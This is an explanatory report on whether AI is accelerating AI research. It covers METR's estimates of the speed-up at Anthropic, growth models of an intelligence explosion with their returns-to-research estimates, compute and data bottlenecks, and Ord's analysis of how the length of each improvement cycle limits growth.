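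Those three points show fast growth, but they don't show that growth is still speeding up. The horizon grew more than 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so it doubled more slowly in the second year. Three models are too few to prove a slowdown, though.

The measure is also getting harder to use. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's January 2026 update increased the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31, still a small number. When METR tested Mythos Preview, it could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete.

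A success rate of 50% is too low for most work that nobody will check. METR also publishes the horizon at an 80% success rate, which is always much shorter, although Anthropic notes that the 80% horizon has followed much the same trend. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, and AI companies work hard to improve their models at this kind of programming. A model can therefore get much better at these tasks without getting better at deciding which experiment is worth running.

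### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had access to that version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been more informative to say "about two".

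METR then made its own estimate by studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

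This estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. The estimated speed-up gets smaller as the measure gets closer to actual progress, falling from eightfold for lines of code to fourfold for the staff's own guesses and about twofold for the index.

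Newer, unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reach that conclusion. But the speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. This may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than those of its rivals.

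Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it describes the important redactions, but readers still have to trust its judgement about evidence that METR says could often be interpreted in several ways.

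### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster pace can have causes other than AI. Epoch AI, which maintains the original index, found that the best score started rising about 90% faster in April 2024. That was roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to training by trial and error. People mostly developed this new approach, and it nearly doubled the pace before AI was doing much of the research. METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier increase.

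METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that computing power for experiments is different because if AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives Anthropic good reason to buy more of it. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45.

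If labour and computing power both double, progress doubles too. If only labour had doubled, progress would have been 46% faster, and if only computing power had doubled, 37% faster. The remaining 17 percentage points come from having more of both. AI's direct contribution is then less than half of the acceleration, and Tadepalli reaches the same conclusion for Anthropic. However, there is no single correct way to divide the last 17 points, and AI is also part of the reason for buying the extra computing power.

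OpenAI's experience supports the idea that computing power for experiments is scarce. In August it placed security restrictions on its model Astra, and the computing power used for one kind of training work on such models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and a plausible case that the cause is automation rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR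 but took no part in its assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, judging the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July to be low but finding it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Researchers also disagree about how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic once estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, which would be fortyfold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a gain of about fivefold would be enough, and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model would require about eightfold. METR's later estimate fits the lower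 figures much better, unless most of the acceleration has causes other than AI.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Anthropic's progress doubled while the company was also adding computing power. Cunningham and colleagues ask when an acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as computing power.

Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as companies need less computing power to train an AI system to a given level of ability. On one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Each improvement in efficiency can make the next one easier to find, or harder if the easy ideas have gone. It also makes AI more capable, so AI does more of the research. The model adds these two effects together. If a 1% rise in efficiency makes new improvements arrive more than 1% faster, growth accelerates by itself.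 If they arrive exactly 1% faster, growth stays exponential, and below that it slows down.

Suppose the first effect is 0.2%. Suppose also that a 1% rise in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that each 1% rise in capability speeds up the search for improvements by 0.8%. The second effect is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4%, and the total is 0.6%, so growth fades without more outside inputs. If AI became twice as useful in research, the second effect would rise to 0.8% and the total to 1%, which would keep growth steady without more outside inputs but would not accelerate it.

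In a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues find that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is about 9% per point. Over ten points, gains of 15% per point would make research about four times as productive, compared with about 2.4 times at 9%.

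The 9% figure relies on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them, and METR's trial showed how unreliable such reports can be. If the engineers overstate the help, the loop is further from the threshold than it appears. But the figure covers the whole period since coding agents appeared, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising. Their September 2026 paper predates METR's November assessment. They would most like companies to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research budgets divide between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

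METR's twofold speed-up is compatible with a loop below the threshold, because Anthropic's progress did not depend on AI alone. The result that would matter most is whether the pace keeps rising if growth in computing power slows. (How fast ideas get harder to find matters too, since this determines the returns to research effort.)

### What AI researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, by Severin Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of this data existed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the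 risks and remedies were.

Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first gets very good at programming, then takes over pieces of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects. One participant hoped for a tool that would let them code five times as fast. About six months later, the median respondent in Anthropic's poll claimed a fourfold gain in output.

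Participants disagreed about what would follow and how soon AI would be able to improve itself. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems that academics don't, but they have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. Participants were also split on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that trigger a strong response when a developer crosses them, although almost all favoured more transparency.

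Of the 20 who said clearly what companies would do with models able to speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep the models for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. Those who expected internal use mentioned competition and the shortage of computing power. If a model makes a company's own researchers much more productive, the company may gain more from using it internally than from selling it to customers. Those who expected a release pointed out that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. Both groups have turned out partly right, since companies sell very capable models and hold stronger ones in reserve.

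The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 accepted. They found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through other participants, so people who take the subject seriously are probably overrepresented. That makes it less surprising that 20 of the 25 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

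### The argument that nobody had observed it

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi argued at the end of 2025 that there had been "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described in the sixty years since Good's paper. According to El Louadi, every experiment designed to produce self-improvement had made modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. El Louadi added that people had invented every major new architecture, that progress followed smooth trends with no sign of acceleration, and that each further gain required more resources.

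El Louadi's claim about smooth trends was already doubtful when he made it, because Epoch AI's index had begun rising faster in April 2024. His main chart could not have shown such a change. He calculated its line from growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes a predictable improvement for each increase. AI-assisted researchers could have found better algorithms twice as fast without changing the line. METR has since found a further acceleration at Anthropic and attributes most of it to AI.

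El Louadi's evidence on rising costs is also weak. He compares research spending, which grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. No model can score above 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach it. A rise from 60% to 76.1% removes 40% of a model's errors, and a rise from 90% to 93.6% removes nearly as large a share, 36%. He also expected the effort needed for each gain to fall if AI were automating its own development. But a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to spend more on research. Tadepalli makes a similar argument about computing power.

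Other parts of El Louadi's case have held up better. People still choose the research goals at Anthropic and OpenAI, and they pay for the growth in computing power. The agents that designed their own experiments on supervising stronger models were working on a problem that people had chosen, and Anthropic has not reported that Claude invented a new architecture for its successor. If Good's process means an AI that improves itself through many generations without human help, El Louadi's count of zero is still correct, but it was never good evidence that AI could not speed up the work of the people who build it.

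## When improvements in AI make further improvement faster

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner, even though researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. AI can speed up research without meeting this requirement. Many recent calculations about an intelligence explosion adapt a model published by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, which describes how research drives economic growth when ideas get harder to find.

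### The growth model

Chan and colleagues write the model as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. Quality is measured relative to earlier software, so if this year's models need a third of the computing power that last year's needed to perform equally well, A has tripled.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62%. Ord calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect".

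The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find, which Ord calls the "fishing-out effect". The growth rate, the percentage by which A rises in a given time, equals E^λ ÷ A^β. If β is 0.5, each doubling of quality cuts the growth rate a fixed staff can achieve by 29%. Whenever β is above zero, growth gradually slows if the staff stays the same size, and keeping it steady requires an ever larger staff.

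### What full automation changes

Now suppose that AI can do all the research. If a software improvement halves the computing power an AI researcher needs, the company can run twice as many on the same chips. The workforce then grows in proportion to software quality, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. The growth rate is now c × A^(λ−β). Each doubling of quality multiplies it by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β.

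Chan and colleagues express this condition through the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving but its growth rate falls. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. While r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Ord uses the letter r differently, for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. His r passes 1 at the same point as Chan and colleagues' r, but the two usually differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, for instance, Chan and colleagues' r is 2 and Ord's is 1.3.

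The substitution E = kA is exact only if better software means AI researchers that take less compute to run. If it means smarter ones, the substitution depends on how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth, which nobody knows. Ord thinks the model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, since it lets the number of AI workers grow without making any of them smarter. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably have little effect on the world.

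### A worked example

Chan and colleagues illustrate the model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before.

The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computing power needed for training. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months in all, the growth rate is more than ten times its starting value. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

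If the doublings continued forever at this ratio, they would all be finished in just under 19 months and software quality would be infinite, so the model must stop matching reality before then. It might also be wrong about the start, because the example begins at today's pace and full automation could make progress faster immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than current systems.

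The estimate of 1.40 for λ is also suspicious. It implies that twice as many researchers would improve the software 2.6 times as fast, which would require them to help one another far more than they got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill, who produced the estimates, call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio r = λ/β is more reliable than either number alone. We can tell from r whether progress accelerates, but the 17 months depend on the difference between λ and β. If we halve both, r stays the same, but a tenfold faster pace takes about 32 months instead of 17.

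### Estimates of r

A simple way to think about r is as the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research input. If software quality doubles three times while the research workforce doubles twice, r is 1.5. (This shortcut works when progress has been growing at a steady percentage rate.)

For output, Ho and Whitfill used existing estimates of how fast AI software has improved. For input, they used the number of research papers in each field. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90% intervals:

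| Field | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727–2.094 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 0.380–2.708 |
| Language models | 1.069–3.212 |

Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which the loop would fade. Only the estimate for language models is clearly above 1, and counting papers is a crude way to measure research. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind these models. Ho and Whitfill think counting more outside research might raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies have.

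Rising computing power probably biases the estimates in the opposite direction. Companies trained ever larger models during the years studied, and some software improvements help much more at large scale. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when it uses little. Suppose one of the three doublings of quality in the simple example happened only because training runs had grown. Without that doubling, r falls from 1.5 to 1. In a software-driven explosion the stock of chips stays roughly constant, so gains that depend on ever larger training runs would run out.

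This bias could be large. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else.

Company data also give lower values. Ho and Whitfill's second method, which uses OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022, implies an r of just under 1. Cunningham and colleagues get 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, so the true value would be higher.

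Even a perfect estimate of r might not apply to an intelligence explosion. Jones designed his model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that it still works when the number grows by orders of magnitude. In the model, an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress immediately, but some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

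### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that supporters of the hypothesis have not justified their assumptions about growth. He says they need to show that AI is improving at an accelerating rate and will keep doing so until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Fast growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would be infinite by 2026, but its growth has since slowed.

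Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was below one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking for them.

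The growth model already allows for the growing difficulty of research through β. One of Thorstad's own examples suggests that an automated workforce can grow fast enough to outweigh this difficulty. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, so keeping chip capacity doubling every two years took 18 times as much effort. Effort doubled about four times while capacity doubled more than 21 times, which makes r about 5. If chips had been able to design chips, and the number of automated designers had grown in line with capacity, the workforce would have grown about three-million-fold while difficulty rose 18-fold.

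This calculation overstates the case for an explosion, because the research effort included more equipment as well as more people, and more people alone would have achieved less. Drug development also looks much less favorable to an explosion than chips do. But the comparison shows that a feedback loop can continue even as ideas get steadily harder to find, if improvements enlarge the research workforce quickly enough.

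Thorstad has a stronger case against assuming that fast growth will last. Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person to show that a small difference in ability can lead to a large difference in what someone designs. Thorstad replies that a single example from the start of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, is weak evidence about later research. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

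However, their kind of explosion does not need growth to last as long as the one Thorstad criticises. Nine doublings multiply software quality by 512, which is less than the 700-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues report for 2019 to 2026. So r would have to stay high for about as much further improvement as the field has made in seven years. Multiplying software quality by 512 would not make AI 512 times as intelligent, just as the 33-million-fold increase in transistors per chip since 1972, another of Thorstad's examples, did not make computers 33 million times as intelligent.

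### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. If a company has a million automated researchers but can run only a hundred large experiments, most of the researchers may have little to do. They could still help by choosing experiments more carefully or by learning more from small ones. The speedup from automated researchers therefore depends heavily on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

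Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies increase computing power per employee when pay rises 1% relative to the price of computing power. Labour and computing power can largely replace each other if the value is above 1, while each is of limited use without more of the other if it is below 1.

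Their simplest model gives 2.58, so the two would be good substitutes and r > 1 would still be the condition for an explosion. But they also tried a version in which progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each calculation became cheaper. This version gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without also running more large experiments would achieve nothing.

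If labour and computing power are poor substitutes for each other, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, although the second version is supposed to measure that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

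In a middle case, extra labour always helps but computing power still matters. Here r has to be multiplied by labour's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's 2024 budget to be about a third. This lowers their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates also fall below 1. But if labour's share were 55%, the language-model estimate would be 1.04, just high enough for an explosion.

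A ceiling on the speed-up can still allow a dramatic acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, by Tom Davidson, works through a case with an elasticity of about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could then speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, which would still fit two and a half years of progress into a month. The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and computing power have equal weight, as they roughly do in Davidson's case, an elasticity of 0.5 limits the speed-up to a factor of two.

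Better software could also reduce the compute that experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so experiments could keep speeding up. A company could then run more experiments if they can stay the same size. But if useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the company could run no more than before, because the improvement reduces the compute needed for both by the same proportion.

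How much AI can speed up its own improvement depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve the method. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale were roughly the ones that took the most computing power to find and confirm.

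Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper version that uses AI systems instead of human researchers. It would be even cheaper for companies to ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Data

AI systems have learned mostly from internet text and demonstrations by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to demonstrate how to do something better than any person can.

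Companies can already use a model's own attempts to improve it in mathematics and programming. The model generates many attempts, a computer checks them, and the model learns from the ones that succeed. Much of AI research can work in the same way, because an agent can change some training code, run it and measure the result. Biology is harder, since a laboratory may need months to test a drug that a model proposes.

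Researchers disagree about how much of AI's past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues quote Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", and contrast it with evidence that better algorithms mainly let models learn more from the same data. If Millidge is right, some past gains will be hard to repeat. Filtering out bad training text, for example, is probably a one-time improvement. But this wouldn't necessarily stop the feedback loop, because AI can also help produce data by designing practice tasks or checking answers.

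The loop requires only the abilities that help to improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. AI progress could therefore accelerate in programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check, while progress in medicine or management still depended on slow feedback from the world.

### Tasks that resist automation

If people still do 10% of a project at their usual speed, even a perfect AI can't speed it up more than tenfold. Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue that a single bottleneck is enough to slow an intelligence explosion.

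But the maximum speed-up rises as people's share of the work falls. If AI takes over 99% of the project, the maximum is a hundredfold. If people's share halves every year, the maximum doubles every year. Progress can therefore keep accelerating as people's share shrinks, even if some human work always remains.

Davidson, Halperin and two colleagues studied this possibility with a mathematical model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They found that sufficiently fast automation of both hardware and software research could in principle produce explosive growth, despite the tasks that AI cannot yet do. But as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, there are no data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

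Their framework also covers loops that run through money, and Cunningham and colleagues use it to add up the strengths of three loops. In the first, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the algorithms. In the second, income from AI pays for more training, and in the third it pays for more experiments and AI researchers. If the strengths are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, so progress accelerates even though none of the loops could do it alone. This would not be a software-driven explosion, though, and it would have to wait for new chips and data centres.

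AI might also be good at improving only some parts of its own software. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one of them almost free but cannot improve the other, the total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI cannot improve limits further progress.

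### Efficiency and capability

The calculations with r start when AI can do all AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli asks whether an explosion could begin earlier, while people still do part of the research. He also objects that the usual model lets quantity replace quality without limit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

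Tadepalli divides research into tasks and tracks two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of useful work that AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. These terms differ slightly from everyday usage, because if AI can already write code, writing better code counts as a gain in efficiency rather than capability.

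Efficiency and capability improvements each have their own version of r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the automated tasks take almost no computing power, but the tasks left to people limit how fast the work gets done. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can take on more tasks, but there is no more AI labour to do them. For example, a company whose chips can run 1,000 AI researchers must spread the same 1,000 over more and more kinds of work.

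Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by comparing two growth rates. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

For capability, he starts with METR's time horizon, which doubled about every 131 days after 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Software progress alone would then cut the share of work that only people can do by more than two thirds a year. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

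All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose and on the model being right. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

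If so, the feedback loop may depend more on how quickly the cost of running AI falls at a fixed level of performance than on gains in capability, such as completing longer tasks. The most impressive demonstrations of AI would then not be the best evidence about whether an explosion is close. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9% to more than threefold a year. The lowest would make the return about 0.1 and the highest about 1.4. The highest is the most relevant because it measures the cost of running AI rather than training it, but it comes from a small set of models over a short period.

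The capability estimate may be too optimistic. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. But some of the hardest decisions in research, such as which of two ideas to pursue, may take an expert only a few minutes, so the time they take is a poor guide to whether AI can make them well.

The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli regards as one of the biggest possible bottlenecks, and the time that each round of improvement takes. It assumes that people always do some share of the work, so it doesn't cover full automation. If AI did all the work, the condition on capability would no longer apply, leaving only the condition on efficiency, which 56% of the simulations met.

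## How the length of each improvement cycle limits growth

In the growth model that Chan and colleagues use, every automated researcher benefits as soon as software improves. In practice, a company has to test an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the improvement can speed up research. Ord calls the time needed to complete this cycle once the generation time. He took the term from the study of populations and epidemics. In an epidemic, it means the average time between one infection and the infections it causes.

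Short delays in a feedback loop hardly matter. If a microphone picks up sound from its own speaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, but people usually hear a continuous howl. In AI research, each step can last months or years, which changes what kinds of growth are possible.

### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen if AI systems joined the scientists who make computers cheaper. The cost of computing power was halving about every four years, and he assumed the pace depended on the size of the scientific community. If AI doubled that community, the cost would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would bring the cost down faster still.

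Ord gives a simplified version in which AI does all the work. Each doubling of computer speed halves the time the AI needs for the next doubling. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The speed therefore doubles infinitely many times in 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Solomonoff's own equations also reach infinity, but the date depends on how much people spend on the machines. If they spend enough each year to buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, the equations reach infinity in less than 5 years. This takes about 11 years at a tenth of that spending and more than 21 at a hundredth. Solomonoff thought the equations would break down before then, but he considered a hundredfold expansion of the scientific community within the 11 years very likely.

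The simplified version shows why the equations must break down. By the tenth doubling, it would have to take less than a day and a half to invent, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. Faster thinking might shorten the inventing, but manufacturing and installing the chips would still take time.

### Ord's theorem

Ord divides progress into separate cycles. Let Tₙ be the length of the *n*th cycle and ΔAₙ the amount that it adds to capability, A. His theorem states that growth is singular, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date, if and only if

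ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

Capability can pass every finite level by a fixed date only if the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time and the gains add up without limit. If the cycle lengths add up to an infinite time, only finitely many cycles can finish by any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If infinitely many cycles finish in a finite time but their gains add up to, say, 200, capability never rises by more than 200. When both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level before the date given by the sum of the cycle lengths.

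Even if each cycle is shorter than the last, infinitely many cycles may not fit into a finite time. Suppose the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows very slowly but eventually passes any number, so the system completes only finitely many cycles by any given date. After ten years it has completed about 12,000, and the next one takes about 43 minutes. If the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*² years instead, infinitely many fit into less than 20 months. Moravec had noticed the same difference in models of computers that design faster computers.

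The theorem gives the same answer if we measure capability on a logarithmic scale, because when a quantity rises without limit, so does its logarithm.

### Why larger gains cannot replace shorter cycles

Growth is faster when each improvement cycle produces a larger gain or takes less time. But if each gain is finite, growth can become singular, meaning infinitely fast, only if the cycle length shrinks towards zero.

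Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years and multiplies A by 2ᴬ. If A starts at 1, it rises to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth cycle, about two years from the start, it has 620 digits. This growth is not singular. In the second, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is very slightly shorter, and adds just 1/*n* to A. This growth is singular, but A takes about 100 years to reach infinity and passes 2,048 only about four seconds before it does.

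So knowing whether growth is singular is almost no help in predicting how soon AI becomes powerful. The theorem is more useful as a warning about equations that ignore cycles. Under the equation dA/dt = A², with time in years and A starting at 2, A reaches infinity after six months. If each cycle instead takes a year and adds A² to A, the first improved system has not arrived by then. A grows from 2 to 6 after one year, 42 after two and 1,806 after three, which is very fast but always finite.

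Doubling times can mislead in the same way, because they combine the length of a cycle with the size of its gain. Suppose every cycle takes a year, and successive cycles multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1½, which seems to suggest that capability will become infinite in a finite time. But five years still contain only five cycles, so capability stays finite. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months. For that to happen, returns to research effort would have to be above 1, and the cycles would also have to keep getting shorter, with no minimum length.

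### What a minimum length does

Suppose the first cycle takes 12 months, each cycle takes 25% less time than the one before, and each doubles capability. The cycles take 12, 9, 6.75, 5.06 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months. Now suppose no cycle can take less than 3 months. The sixth cycle would have taken 2.85 months, so it takes 3 months instead, as does every later cycle.

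| Months from the start | Growth with no minimum | Growth with a 3-month minimum | Growth if every cycle takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4-fold | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| 36 | 16-fold | 16-fold | 8-fold |
| 42 | 128-fold | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| 47 | 8,192-fold | 256-fold | 8-fold |
| 48 | Infinite | 256-fold | 16-fold |
| 60 | – | 4,096-fold | 32-fold |

With the minimum, eight cycles are complete by month 48. After the fifth cycle, capability doubles every three months, or 16-fold a year.

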